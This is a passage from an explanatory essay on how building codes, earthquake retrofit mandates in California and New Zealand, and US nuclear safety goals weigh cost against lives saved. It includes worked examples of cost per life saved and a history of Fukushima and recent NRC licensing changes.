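The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) estimates that modern codes, covering several natural hazards, add only about 1% to construction costs compared with 1990 standards. For each year of new construction, the earthquake rules added over about 30 years cost $600 million and save $7 billion in the long run, a ratio of 12 to 1. This ratio averages three decades of changes, so it doesn't show whether the latest ones were worth their cost. The International Code Council, which publishes the International Building Code, helped pay for the research on adopting codes, according to the institute's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves 2019 Report* (2019).

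The institute also estimated that making new buildings in earthquake-prone areas up to three times stronger and stiffer than the code requires would cost $1.2 billion for a year of construction and save $4.3 billion. If these estimates are right, the code requires much less than cost-benefit analysis would recommend, unlike the rules for some dams, which go well beyond what it would recommend.

A hypothetical $10 million building illustrates the cost per life saved. It just meets the target of 1 in 5,000, and a collapse would destroy it and kill ten people. Making it 1.5 times stronger cuts the yearly chance of collapse to about 1 in 11,000, as in the hospital example. This saves 0.0011 lives and $1,100 of property a year. If the extra strength adds 1% to the construction cost, the added cost is about $4,300 a year over 50 years at 3.5%, or $2.8 million per life saved after subtracting the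 property saved. If it adds 5%, the net cost is $18 million per life, somewhat above the American VSL of $14.2 million. Counting damage from earthquakes that don't cause a collapse would lower both figures.

### Earthquakes that exceeded the maps

Shaking can exceed the mapped level even when the map is correct. On a correct map of 2,475-year shaking, about 2% of sites should have shaking above the mapped level in any 50 years. The chance is much higher in a large earthquake. According to the Project 17 report, a repeat of the New Madrid earthquakes would have about a 30% chance of exceeding the 2,475-year level for short buildings in Memphis.

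Testing an earthquake hazard map properly requires many sites and a long time. If the map were correct, we would expect shaking to exceed the mapped level at two of 100 independent sites over 50 years. If the true probability were twice as high, there would still be a 23% chance of two or fewer exceedances. Real sites are also not independent, because one earthquake shakes many of them.

The clearest failures have come from earthquakes missing from the list of sources. In February 2011, a previously unknown fault ruptured close to Christchurch, New Zealand. The shaking in the city center exceeded the 500-year level used for ordinary buildings and, for some types of building, the 2,500-year level. Of the 185 people who died, 133 were in two office buildings from the 1960s and 1980s, while most newer buildings stood. New Zealand then raised the city's hazard factor, which sets the design shaking,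 from 0.22 to 0.30. A month after the Christchurch earthquake, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan, on a stretch of the plate boundary where the national hazard map had included only much smaller ones.

Maps can also leave out the effect of local ground. Seattle stands on a deep basin of sediment that amplifies shaking, but the 2016 edition of ASCE 7 did not account for this amplification. When engineers included the basin in models of concrete-wall buildings of 4 to 24 stories, they estimated an average collapse risk of 2.1% in 50 years, about twice the target.

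### Changes in 2025 and 2026

California's current building code took effect on January 1, 2026, and adopted the 2022 edition of ASCE 7. That edition keeps the 1% target and a modified version of the caps near faults. Engineers now get the design shaking for a site from a USGS database. The construction magazine ENR called this one of the most significant changes in the 2020 NEHRP Provisions.

The next edition of the provisions was planned for 2026. *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*, a conference notice from the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute (EERI), says this edition is expected to lead to the 2028 edition of ASCE 7 and then to the 2030 International Building Code. AWC's *Shaping Seismic and Wind Design Criteria*, an update from the wood industry's trade body, reports that many proposed changes to ASCE 7 are based on the new provisions.

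Barrett explains in *Community Resilience is Now at the Center of Modern Model Building Code* that the planners of the 2026 edition also wanted rules for "functional recovery," or how soon people can use a building again after an earthquake. Such rules would go beyond the code's traditional focus on preventing deaths.

In a FEMA study of about 800 model buildings, the modeled chance of collapse under the mapped shaking rose as that shaking got stronger, even though the code already requires proportionally stronger buildings where shaking is stronger. FEMA concludes that in regions with very strong shaking, where nearly 43 million Americans live, the code may need to require more strength for buildings to meet the existing collapse targets.

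## Strengthening old buildings against earthquakes

The 1% collapse target applies to new buildings. Most cities also have buildings from before modern earthquake codes, and owners can make those safer only by strengthening them (retrofitting) or demolishing them. Unreinforced masonry buildings, which have walls of brick, stone or concrete block with no steel inside, are among the most dangerous. In an earthquake, the façade or parapet can break away and fall on people in the street, even if the rest of the building stands.

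### Why a retrofit costs more per life

Adding strength to a new building is cheap because the builders are already putting up a frame. In an old building, workers have to open finished walls and floors, often after the tenants have moved out. The *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) from MBIE, New Zealand's building ministry, notes that the cost of strengthening can approach or exceed the building's market value. Until the recent reform, strengthening work in New Zealand could also oblige the owner to improve fire exits and access for disabled people. An old building also has fewer years left in which the work could save lives.

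On the other hand, an old brick building is much more likely to collapse than a new one, so strengthening it can remove more risk. To see whether that makes up for the cost, we need the number of lives the work saves each year:

lives saved per year = (p₀ − p₁) × N × d,

where p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of collapse before and after the work, N is the average number of people inside, counting nights and weekends, and d is the share of them a collapse would kill. The yearly cost is

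C × r/(1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ),

where C is the cost of the work, r is the discount rate and n is the remaining life of the building in years. Dividing the yearly cost by the lives saved gives the cost per life saved, before subtracting any damage averted.

### One brick building

MBIE's estimates imply that fully strengthening an average two-story masonry building costs about NZ$1.185 million. Spread over 50 years at MBIE's 2% discount rate, this comes to about NZ$37,700 a year.

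Suppose the building is a shop in a city with frequent earthquakes, and 20 people are inside for 42 hours a week, which averages to five people around the clock. If strengthening cuts the yearly chance of collapse from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, and a collapse would kill one occupant in ten, it saves 0.0005 lives a year, or one life every 2,000 years. The strengthening then costs NZ$75 million per life saved, compared with the New Zealand Treasury's value of a statistical life of NZ$17.5 million (about US$10 million). If a collapse would also destroy NZ$1 million of property, counting that benefit would reduce the cost by only NZ$1,000 a year.

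The next table varies the number of people and the chance of an earthquake, and keeps the cost of the work the same.

| Yearly chance of collapse, before and after | 1 person inside on average | 5 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 | NZ$377 million | NZ$75 million | NZ$7.5 million |
| 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 | NZ$3.8 billion | NZ$750 million | NZ$75 million |
| 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000 | NZ$38 billion | NZ$7.5 billion | NZ$750 million |

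The same retrofit costs about 5,000 times as much per life saved in the most expensive case as in the cheapest, and only in the crowded building in the dangerous city is that cost below the value of a statistical life (VSL). The other inputs matter less. For the shop, the cost per life saved rises from NZ$75 million to about NZ$145 million if the building has only 20 years left, or to NZ$130 million at a 5% discount rate. It falls from NZ$75 million to NZ$15 million if a collapse would kill half the occupants.

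### California's mandates

California required local governments to identify their unreinforced masonry buildings and set up programs to reduce the risk, but let them decide how. According to MBIE, 134 made strengthening mandatory and 39 made it voluntary. About 90% of owners complied over 20 years under the mandatory programs, while only 13% to 25% of buildings were retrofitted under the voluntary ones. Such a large gap probably isn't due only to willing owners, though places that chose a mandate may have had more of them to begin with.

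In 2015, Los Angeles extended its required strengthening to other kinds of building. Owners of wood-frame apartment blocks with a weak first story, often used for parking, have seven years from the city's order to finish the work. Owners of older concrete buildings have 25 years. A long deadline lets owners spread the cost or combine the work with a renovation, but it leaves people in weak buildings longer.

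California's hospital law requires much more. By 2030, hospitals must be able to stay standing and keep treating patients after a large earthquake. Most of those that miss the standard would have to stop operating as general acute-care hospitals. *灣區醫院重建 接軌抗震新標準*, a Chinese-language report in the World Journal, cites California Hospital Association figures that hospitals have already spent $60 billion and need to spend another $75 billion. An industry publication's analysis of state data found that 45% of the state's hospitals did not yet meet the 2030 standard.

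Spread over 50 years at 3.5%, $75 billion is $3.2 billion a year. At the American VSL of $14.2 million, the work would have to save about 225 lives a year to justify that cost. The hospital collapse in Sylmar in 1971, which World Journal cites as a reason for the rules, killed 47 people. But the association represents the hospitals that pay, and some of the money is for things other than earthquake safety. Kaiser Permanente's replacement hospital in San Jose, for example, will be twice the size of the old one. The calculation also leaves out patients who would die after an earthquake because the nearest hospital had closed, though preventing those deaths is a main purpose of the law.

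Hospitals warn that the cost of strengthening their buildings will force them to cut services. In Becker's Hospital Review's *‘No meaningful relief’ from HR 1 headwinds in California’s budget proposal*, the head of Scripps Health complains that the state ignores the burden of unfunded mandates like the earthquake rules. Some small and rural hospitals can get three more years to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let every hospital apply for five more years, saying hospitals had known about the deadline for 30 years. Groups representing structural engineers and nurses had opposed the extension.

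### New Zealand after Christchurch

The Christchurch earthquake of 2011 killed 185 people and did more than NZ$40 billion of damage. Most of the victims died in two concrete office buildings, the six-story Canterbury Television building and the five-story Pyne Gould Corporation building. Masonry that fell on pedestrians and vehicles caused 70% of the deaths elsewhere and injured another 110 people.

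A royal commission recommended widespread changes, and in 2016 parliament passed a national law on "earthquake-prone" buildings, which took effect the next year. Local councils had to find buildings that met less than 34% of the standard for a new one. Owners then had to strengthen or demolish them within 15 years where the earthquake hazard was high, 25 years where it was medium and 35 years where it was low. In the high and medium zones, owners of priority buildings had half as long. These included hospitals, schools and buildings with masonry that could fall on busy streets.

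By August 2025, councils had identified about 8,100 earthquake-prone buildings. Owners had dealt with about 1,500, and a third of those came off the register because a new assessment put them above 34%. Before the government extended most deadlines by four years in 2024, Wellington's council estimated that at least 63% of the city's earthquake-prone buildings might miss deadlines in 2025 and 2027.

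Councils also found the law hard to enforce. They could ask a court to fine an owner up to NZ$300,000, or do the work themselves and try to recover the cost. In 2021 Wellington's council won the right to strengthen two heritage buildings whose owners had missed their deadlines, but never started because the work was too expensive. One building later burned and came down, and the other is empty and derelict.

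### Two official studies that disagree

While the government was preparing the 2016 law, it had a cost-benefit analysis that found strengthening would cost far more than it returned. MBIE's *Indicative CBA Model for Earthquake prone building review* (2012) covered the policy then in force, which aimed for about the same strength as the new law over an average of 28 years. It estimated that the work would cost NZ$958 million in present value and bring NZ$25 million in benefits, less than 3 cents for each dollar. Finishing within 15 years would cost another NZ$760 million and add NZ$11 million in benefits. Requiring 67% of the new-building standard would reduce the return to about 1 cent per dollar.

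The analysts used estimates from GNS, New Zealand's geological research institute. Nationwide, strengthening would reduce expected deaths from 0.96 to 0.72 a year, even if every earthquake struck during working hours. Over the model's 75 years, that would save 18 lives for NZ$3.6 billion of work before discounting, or NZ$200 million per life. About half of those lives are in Wellington, where the work would save one person every eight years, compared with one every 4,300 years in Auckland City.

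The model understates the benefits of strengthening. Earthquakes had killed an average of three people a year in New Zealand over the previous 169 years, three times what the model predicted without strengthening. For Christchurch, it predicted about one death in 74 years, although 185 people had died there the year before. It left out buildings newer than 1976, including the Canterbury Television building. The analysts therefore reran the model using the country's highest earthquake probabilities for every city. Expected deaths rose to eight a year, but the costs of strengthening were still well above the benefits.

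In its 2025 analysis, MBIE concluded the opposite for most of the country. The table shows the benefits per dollar spent under the 2016 law and under the reform the ministry recommended.

| Region | 2016 law | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Auckland | 0.3 | No required work |
| Taranaki | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Canterbury, which includes Christchurch | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Wellington | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Hawke's Bay | 4.2 | 9.9 |

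The newer analysis includes losses that the older one left out, such as business disruption, displacement and mental illness. It also uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of NZ$17.5 million, up from NZ$4.9 million in 2017. MBIE calls the new figure "extremely high" and points out that life insurance typically pays only NZ$150,000 to NZ$200,000. That is a poor comparison, because life insurance replaces a family's income and doesn't measure what people would pay to avoid dying. Still, the result could depend on the VSL. If avoided deaths were the only benefit, using the 2017 value would reduce Wellington's benefit-cost ratio from 3.2 to 0.9.

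Neither change is large enough to reconcile the two studies. In 2012 the benefits were about NZ$1,400 per building. In 2025 the average cost was about NZ$2.1 million per building, so a benefit-cost ratio of 1 would require benefits more than a thousand times those of 2012. Part of the difference may come from how the analysts treated earthquake probabilities. MBIE's national estimate of avoided damage assumes that a major earthquake strikes every region at once, which the ministry calls implausible but necessary for the modeling. The ministry refers readers to a consultancy report, Beca's *Economic Analysis of New Zealand's Earthquake-Prone Buildings* (2025), for the full method and describes its own results as a general indication. MBIE's internal review panel found that the statement only "partially meets" its criteria. The ranking of regions is more credible than the ratios because both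 studies find a far stronger case for strengthening in Wellington than in Auckland.

### The reform

New Zealand's government announced its reform in September 2025. Xinhua's *New Zealand reforms earthquake-prone building rules* (2026) reports that Parliament passed it unanimously on September 18, 2026. It became law a week later. According to MBIE's *Focusing the earthquake-prone building (EPB) system* (2025, since updated), the first changes took effect on September 26, 2026, and the rest will follow on July 1, 2027.

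The first changes removed Auckland, the upper North Island and the Chatham Islands from the system. From July, the rules elsewhere will cover only unreinforced masonry and high-risk buildings of three or more stories made of heavy materials, usually concrete. MBIE estimated that about 2,850 of the 5,212 buildings then in the system would leave it. Of the rest, about 840 small masonry buildings in country towns would stay on a public register with no required work. Owners would have to secure the façades of about 1,200 buildings, fix the worst weaknesses of 220 concrete buildings, and strengthen 80 tall masonry buildings throughout.

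Securing the façade costs about a fifth as much as a full retrofit. In the example of the shop, it would cost NZ$235,000, or NZ$7,500 a year. Suppose the façade has a 1 in 200 chance of falling each year, and securing it cuts this to 1 in 1,000. If someone is below it half the time and would have a three in ten chance of dying when it fell, the work saves 0.0006 lives a year, at about NZ$12 million per life saved. The rest of the retrofit protects the people inside and costs NZ$30,200 a year, or NZ$60 million per life saved. A law that requires only the façade work therefore secures the less expensive safety improvement but leaves the shop's customers and staff at the same risk as before while they are inside.

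MBIE's comparison of the options shows the same pattern for the whole country.

| Rules | Cost to owners | Risk to life (2016 law = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 law | NZ$10.9 billion | 1 |
| High-risk masonry and concrete, all regions | NZ$4 billion | About 1.2 |
| The reform | NZ$2.7 billion | About 1.3 |
| No rules | NZ$0 | 2.04 |

The reform keeps about 70% of the old law's reduction in risk for a quarter of the cost. The work it drops would have cost owners NZ$8.2 billion, about 7.5 times as much per unit of risk removed as the NZ$2.7 billion of work it still requires. These estimates assume that every owner complies. At any equal rate of compliance, the old law would save more lives. But if owners would have completed less than about 71% of the risk reduction the old law required, and all of them obey the new rules, the reform would make people safer.

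The government has also made the remaining duties easier to postpone. MBIE's analysis proposed letting councils extend deadlines by up to five years, but the minister's announcement, the National Party's *Earthquake-prone building system refocused* (2025), raised the limit to 15. Some owners may still have to do more than the law requires, because leases and other contracts with stricter standards may remain enforceable, according to Mondaq's *Four Reforms Reshaping The New Zealand Property Law Landscape* (2026).

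### What owners owe the people inside

Critics of the old rules argued that the money could save more lives elsewhere. In Scoop's *Ministry’s earthquake strengthening consultation paper alarmist and misleading*, a press statement against the proposals that led to the 2016 law, the economist Ian Harrison estimated that they would save 0.25 lives a year for more than NZ$4 billion, and that the same money spent on road safety could possibly save more than 20. Over 75 years at a 2% discount rate, that is about NZ$410 million per life for strengthening and NZ$5 million for roads. Building and Construction Minister Simon Watts made a similar argument in New Zealand Government's *Govt delivers earthquake-prone building reforms* (2026), but he wanted the money to go to businesses and jobs, which would not necessarily save lives. Private owners pay for most retrofits, so relieving them of the work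 doesn't put any money into road safety.

Harrison's figures also depend on the earthquake estimates of the time. He put the costs at 1,762 times the benefits in Auckland and 888 times in Dunedin, according to Scoop. The government has since moved Dunedin from the low to the medium zone because of the 2022 national hazard model, and left Auckland in the low zone. The group of engineers, council staff, risk experts and owners that advised on the reform supported more targeted rules but warned against treating "low hazard" as low risk. MBIE says a low zone in New Zealand would count as moderate to high in Australia.

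A landlord decides whether to strengthen a building, but tenants, customers and passersby may die if it falls, and few of them know its condition. MBIE gives this as the main reason for regulating at all. In research it commissioned, the public strongly supported regulation to protect life, and most people thought owners should pay.

On a duty-based view, the risk to each person matters more than the number of people inside. An employee who spends a quarter of the week in the hypothetical shop has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of dying in a collapse, however many colleagues are there. That is 50 times the level that Britain's HSE regards as broadly acceptable, though below its upper limit for the public. The retrofit's cost per life saved is ten times higher in a shop with a tenth as many people, although each of them faces the same risk. In a low-hazard city, where the chance of collapse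 is 1 in 50,000, the same employee's risk is 1 in 2 million. Both the duty-based view and the cost per life saved then weigh against requiring a retrofit, so the case for leaving Auckland out is strong.

Cost and safety conflict for lightly used masonry buildings in small towns with a high earthquake hazard. Owners often can't borrow enough for a retrofit, and the National Party's *Earthquake-prone buildings Bill passes first reading* (2025) estimates that reforming New Zealand's rules for earthquake-prone buildings will save provincial areas about NZ$1.2 billion. But the reform also lets owners of one- and two-story masonry buildings in these towns remove the warning notice at the door. The risk will still be listed on the public register, but the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment expects few people in small towns to check it.

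## Nuclear plants: design-basis events and safety goals

FERC lets the owner of an American dam meet either a standard for the flood the dam must survive or a limit on risk. Nuclear regulators apply both kinds of rule to the same plant. To get a license, the owner must show that the reactor would withstand a list of accidents and natural hazards, known as the design basis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has safety goals for the maximum risk that nuclear plants should add to the lives of people nearby.

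### Licensing against a list of accidents

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt within hours. Many accidents on the list therefore involve a loss of cooling, such as a sudden break in the largest pipe that carries water to the reactor. For that accident, American rules require the emergency cooling to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), even if the plant has lost outside power and one part of the safety system fails.

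Engineers make these calculations pessimistic on purpose. Under the NRC's newest rules, in eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* (2026), they can count only on equipment classed as safety-related, not on the plant's other pumps and valves. They must also show that a person at the edge of the site would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in any two hours, the limit in eCFR's *Siting Requirements* (2026). This dose is about 80 years of natural background radiation in the United States. The NRC explains in a footnote, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that 25 rem is a reference value for judging designs and not an acceptable dose for the public.

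Designers also rely on "defense in depth." The NRC, in a definition reposted by Lexaris, describes this as using two or more independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on one layer alone. The layers include the metal tubes that hold the fuel, the reactor vessel, the containment building and the emergency plans for the area.

Important systems also have backups. Suppose a plant has two diesel generators, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flooded basement, both fail about 1 time in 900.

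Regulators also expect some protection against accidents worse than the design basis. European regulators call these "design extension conditions" and divide them into those in which the plant can still prevent severe fuel damage and those in which analysts assume the fuel is already badly damaged (Greenpeace, 2021). According to World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima*, the plant should have enough margin to avoid "cliff edge effects," where slightly worse conditions make a severe accident unavoidable. Floods are a common example, because water just above the top of a wall can disable everything behind it.

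### How rare the design earthquake and flood are

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) requires design-basis events for natural hazards to have a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, according to Umweltbundesamt, the Austrian environment agency. Over 60 years of operation, a plant has a 0.6% chance of experiencing a worse event. As with a dike, safety margins should make an accident less likely than that.

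Umweltbundesamt objected that France did not fully follow the WENRA rules, because it chose its design earthquakes without using probabilities. French engineers took the strongest known earthquake in the region, assumed it would strike as close to the plant as the geology allowed, and added half a unit of magnitude. The resulting design earthquake has no return period, like the probable maximum flood for dams.

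American engineers once used a similar method. Since 2007, the NRC has recommended one that begins with a performance target, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that an important structure starts to deform permanently. This happens well before collapse. Engineers read two levels of shaking from the site's hazard curve, with yearly chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. They multiply the first by a design factor,

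design factor = 0.6 × A^0.8, or 1 if that is larger,

where A is the second level divided by the first. Suppose the two levels are 0.30 g and 0.75 g. A is then 2.5, the factor is 1.25, and the plant must withstand about 0.37 g. If the hazard curve is a straight line on logarithmic scales between the two levels, this shaking has a yearly chance of about 1 in 17,500. The rest of the reduction to 1 in 100,000 comes from the margins in the structural codes, which aim for less than a 1% chance of failure at the design shaking and less than 10% at one and a half times that level.

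American plants have traditionally used the probable maximum flood, or its equivalents for storm surges and tsunamis, as the design event for flooding. The NRC's newest siting rules require owners to estimate the frequency and size of each hazard at the site, but don't set a yearly probability for the design event.

### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

A plant can pass every test on the list and still have some chance of a meltdown. The NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, introduced the first full method for estimating that chance, probabilistic risk assessment. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, describe its three levels: damage to the core, release of radiation from the containment, and harm to people and the environment.

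Analysts start with something that goes wrong and draw an event tree, which branches each time a safety system works or fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years. When it does, all its diesel generators fail one time in 1,000. Workers then fail to restore power before the batteries run out one time in ten. If the core then melts, the containment fails early one time in ten.

| Path through the tree | Calculation | Yearly chance | Result |
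|---|---|---|---|
| Generators work | 1/20 × 0.999 | About 1 in 20 | No damage |
| Generators fail, workers restore power | 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 0.9 | 1 in 22,000 | No damage |
| Power stays off, containment holds | 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 0.9 | 1 in 220,000 | Core damage |
| Power stays off, containment fails early | 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 | 1 in 2 million | Core damage and a large early release |

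The last two paths together give a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of core damage. Analysts repeat this calculation for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and other starting events, and add the results to get the plant's core damage frequency.

The 1975 study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It found that small leaks and equipment failures contributed more to the risk than a break in the largest pipe. Guerra and Khlaaf note that the study's data on equipment reliability were uncertain and that it overlooked causes such as earthquakes and aging. In January 1979, after a critical review, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania let cooling water escape, the operators cut back the emergency cooling by mistake, and about half the core melted. The study had identified this kind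 of small leak as dangerous, and the accident revived interest in its method.

The estimates can still vary greatly with the analysts' assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which criticizes the NRC's use of them, gives the example of Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but a recalculation reduced this to twice as likely.

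### The US safety goals of 1986

After the Three Mile Island accident, investigators urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) drafted the first numerical goals in 1980, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The final policy of August 1986 has two qualitative goals. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or below that of other ways to generate electricity.

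The NRC uses two numerical objectives to judge whether plants meet these goals. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

In the 1980s, an American's yearly chance of dying was about 1 in 2,000 from accidents and 1 in 500 from cancer. Analysts still use 0.1% of each of these figures as absolute limits. The table also lists two working limits that are easier to check.

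| Measure | Yearly limit per plant or reactor |
|---|---|
| Prompt death of an average person within 1 mile | 1 in 2 million |
| Cancer death of an average person within 10 miles | 1 in 500,000 |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 |

A large early release is one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. If such a release has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and would kill up to one in 20 of the people within a mile, their yearly risk of dying from it is at most 1 in 2 million. That is a twentieth of the Dutch limit on a person's risk of dying in a flood.

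The limit on core damage is much less strict. If each of the 94 American reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, the country could expect one such accident about every 106 years.

The NRC does not use the health objectives as licensing requirements. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk estimates were too uncertain for this use, and that the goals should be used to judge the regulations as a whole. They noted that the plants sampled appeared to do better than the health objectives. That year they also declined to require a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 for new designs, although the industry had adopted it as its own target.

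In 1986 the NRC also proposed limiting the chance of a large release to 1 in a million a year, but its staff struggled to define "large." In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, so the NRC dropped the effort. The staff later chose the limit on large early releases to match the objective for prompt deaths.

Both health objectives measure individual risk, so a plant near a large city can meet them as easily as one in a desert. The ACRS proposed separate limits on societal risk in 1980, but the final policy sets no numerical goal for it and no goal of any kind for contaminated land.

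### What the accident record shows

Commercial reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. In that time, three accidents have severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core per 4,000.

If every reactor had exactly met the American limit of 1 in 10,000, we would expect two accidents. The chance of three or more would be 32%, so the record doesn't show that the average risk was above the limit. But it is strong evidence that the average wasn't much lower, because at 1 in 100,000 the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 1 in 900. Counting the five damaged cores separately would give a higher estimate of the risk, but the three at Fukushima failed for the same reason, so they weren't independent.

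The count also depends on whether it includes smaller accidents. Some fuel melted at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding these three accidents doubles the total to six, or one per 3,300 reactor-years.

A worldwide average is a poor guide to any one plant. Chernobyl had a Soviet design without a full containment building, and operators have improved many plants since Three Mile Island. But even an accident-free record would be too short to show that a modern plant meets the limit. To be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. The 94 American reactors would take about 320 years to accumulate that many.

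### The tsunami at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, the magnitude 9 earthquake off northeastern Japan cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 meters high flooded the site, where the main buildings stood 10 meters above sea level. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators stayed in service. Without cooling, the three cores melted over the next few days.

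The original design basis for the Fukushima Daiichi plant was a tsunami of 3.1 meters, based on the waves that reached the area after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised this to 5.7 meters in 2002 and 6.1 meters in 2009. In 2008 its own engineers had calculated that an earthquake farther south along the offshore trench could send water up to 15.7 meters at the site. TEPCO asked for more study and did not build new defenses.

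Sand deposits from a tsunami in 869 and earlier ones suggested that giant waves struck this coast about once every thousand years. If so, a tsunami larger than TEPCO's design tsunami was about ten times as likely as WENRA's reference level would allow. The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake, stood almost 14 meters above the sea after the ground sank. The tsunami there reached about 13 meters, and the plant's reactors shut down safely.

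An event tree that omits a hazard can greatly understate the risk of core damage. If a wave with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would disable every source of power and melt the core, it adds 200 times the core damage risk calculated for ordinary power failures. Better generators would hardly change the total, but a higher site, a sea wall or watertight rooms would lower it.

European governments responded with "stress tests" of their plants. According to WENRA's *Natural Hazard Specific Guidance Documents*, those tests led to the new reference levels for natural hazards. Under WENRA's *Guidance on Safety Reference Levels of Issue T* (2015), plants should identify related hazards, such as an earthquake and the tsunami it causes, and keep cliff-edge effects well away from the design basis. WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021) extended these rules to all external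 hazards. Japan created a new regulator, which applied stricter rules to existing plants from 2013. In 2024 the regulator refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

In 2012 the NRC told the owners of American plants to re-estimate their earthquake and flood hazards with current methods. For most plants, the new estimates showed that at least one kind of flood could exceed the design basis. Owners also bought portable pumps and generators for accidents beyond the design basis. In 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to drop a proposed rule requiring owners to protect this equipment against the newly estimated hazards. The majority preferred to deal with those hazards plant by plant.

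Fukushima also exposed a gap in the American goals. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes, but the accident did no harm by the NRC's measure of prompt deaths, because radiation caused none among the plant's neighbors. NRC staff later offered the commissioners the option of exploring a policy on property damage outside the plant, and most of the ACRS supported it. In 2013 the commissioners chose only to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis. They said economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as public health and safety.

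### Changes to US licensing in 2025 and 2026

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to speed up licensing and to reconsider its model of radiation harm, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that demand for electricity from AI companies is driving such changes, and that nobody has properly tested alternatives to the model. If the NRC assumed less harm from small doses, a plant's estimated cancer risk would fall without any change to the plant.

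The most important new rule so far is Part 53, which NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) put into effect on April 29, 2026. Congress ordered it in 2019, well before the executive order. Part 53 is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the two older licensing routes remain open.

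Part 53 keeps the pessimistic analysis of design-basis accidents and the 25 rem limit. For other accidents, owners must use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or both. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives acceptable to the NRC, but gives no numbers. An earlier staff draft of the rule included the two health objectives, but the commissioners had them removed in 2024. Developers can still use an industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020, which applies the limits of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), from a group that supports advanced reactors, accepts that such metrics can't establish adequate protection on their own.

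Under the siting rules in Part 53, a reactor must normally be a minimum distance from the nearest population center, but the NRC can now accept a closer site if it judges the risks to society acceptable compared with the benefits. The rule sets no limit on the number of possible deaths.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a further overhaul of reactor licensing, 553 pages long. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) calls it possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. A separate final rule lets applicants reuse safety evidence from reactors that the energy or defense department has authorized. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports objections that those departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet all its safety requirements and that it will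 review their applications independently.

The NRC is also narrowing the role of the ACRS, the committee that drafted the first safety goals. Under a rule published on November 17, 2026, the committee would review only what the law requires and focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It would lose its authority to recommend new rules and its right to an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The change takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17.

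## What nuclear regulation pays to save a life

The NRC's safety goals limit how much a reactor adds to its neighbors' risk of death, but they don't specify how much the owner should pay to reduce that risk. To decide whether a safety improvement is worth requiring, the NRC uses an official price based on an ordinary value of a statistical life (VSL). The improvements it has ordered and turned down imply a second price, which can be many times higher.

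### The official price

The NRC puts a price on radiation dose rather than on deaths. It counts dose in person-rem. One person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a thousandth of a rem received by each of 1,000 people. Adding up doses this way makes sense only if the risk of cancer is proportional to dose, as the NRC's linear model assumes. The price is then

price per person-rem = VSL × chance of a fatal cancer per rem.

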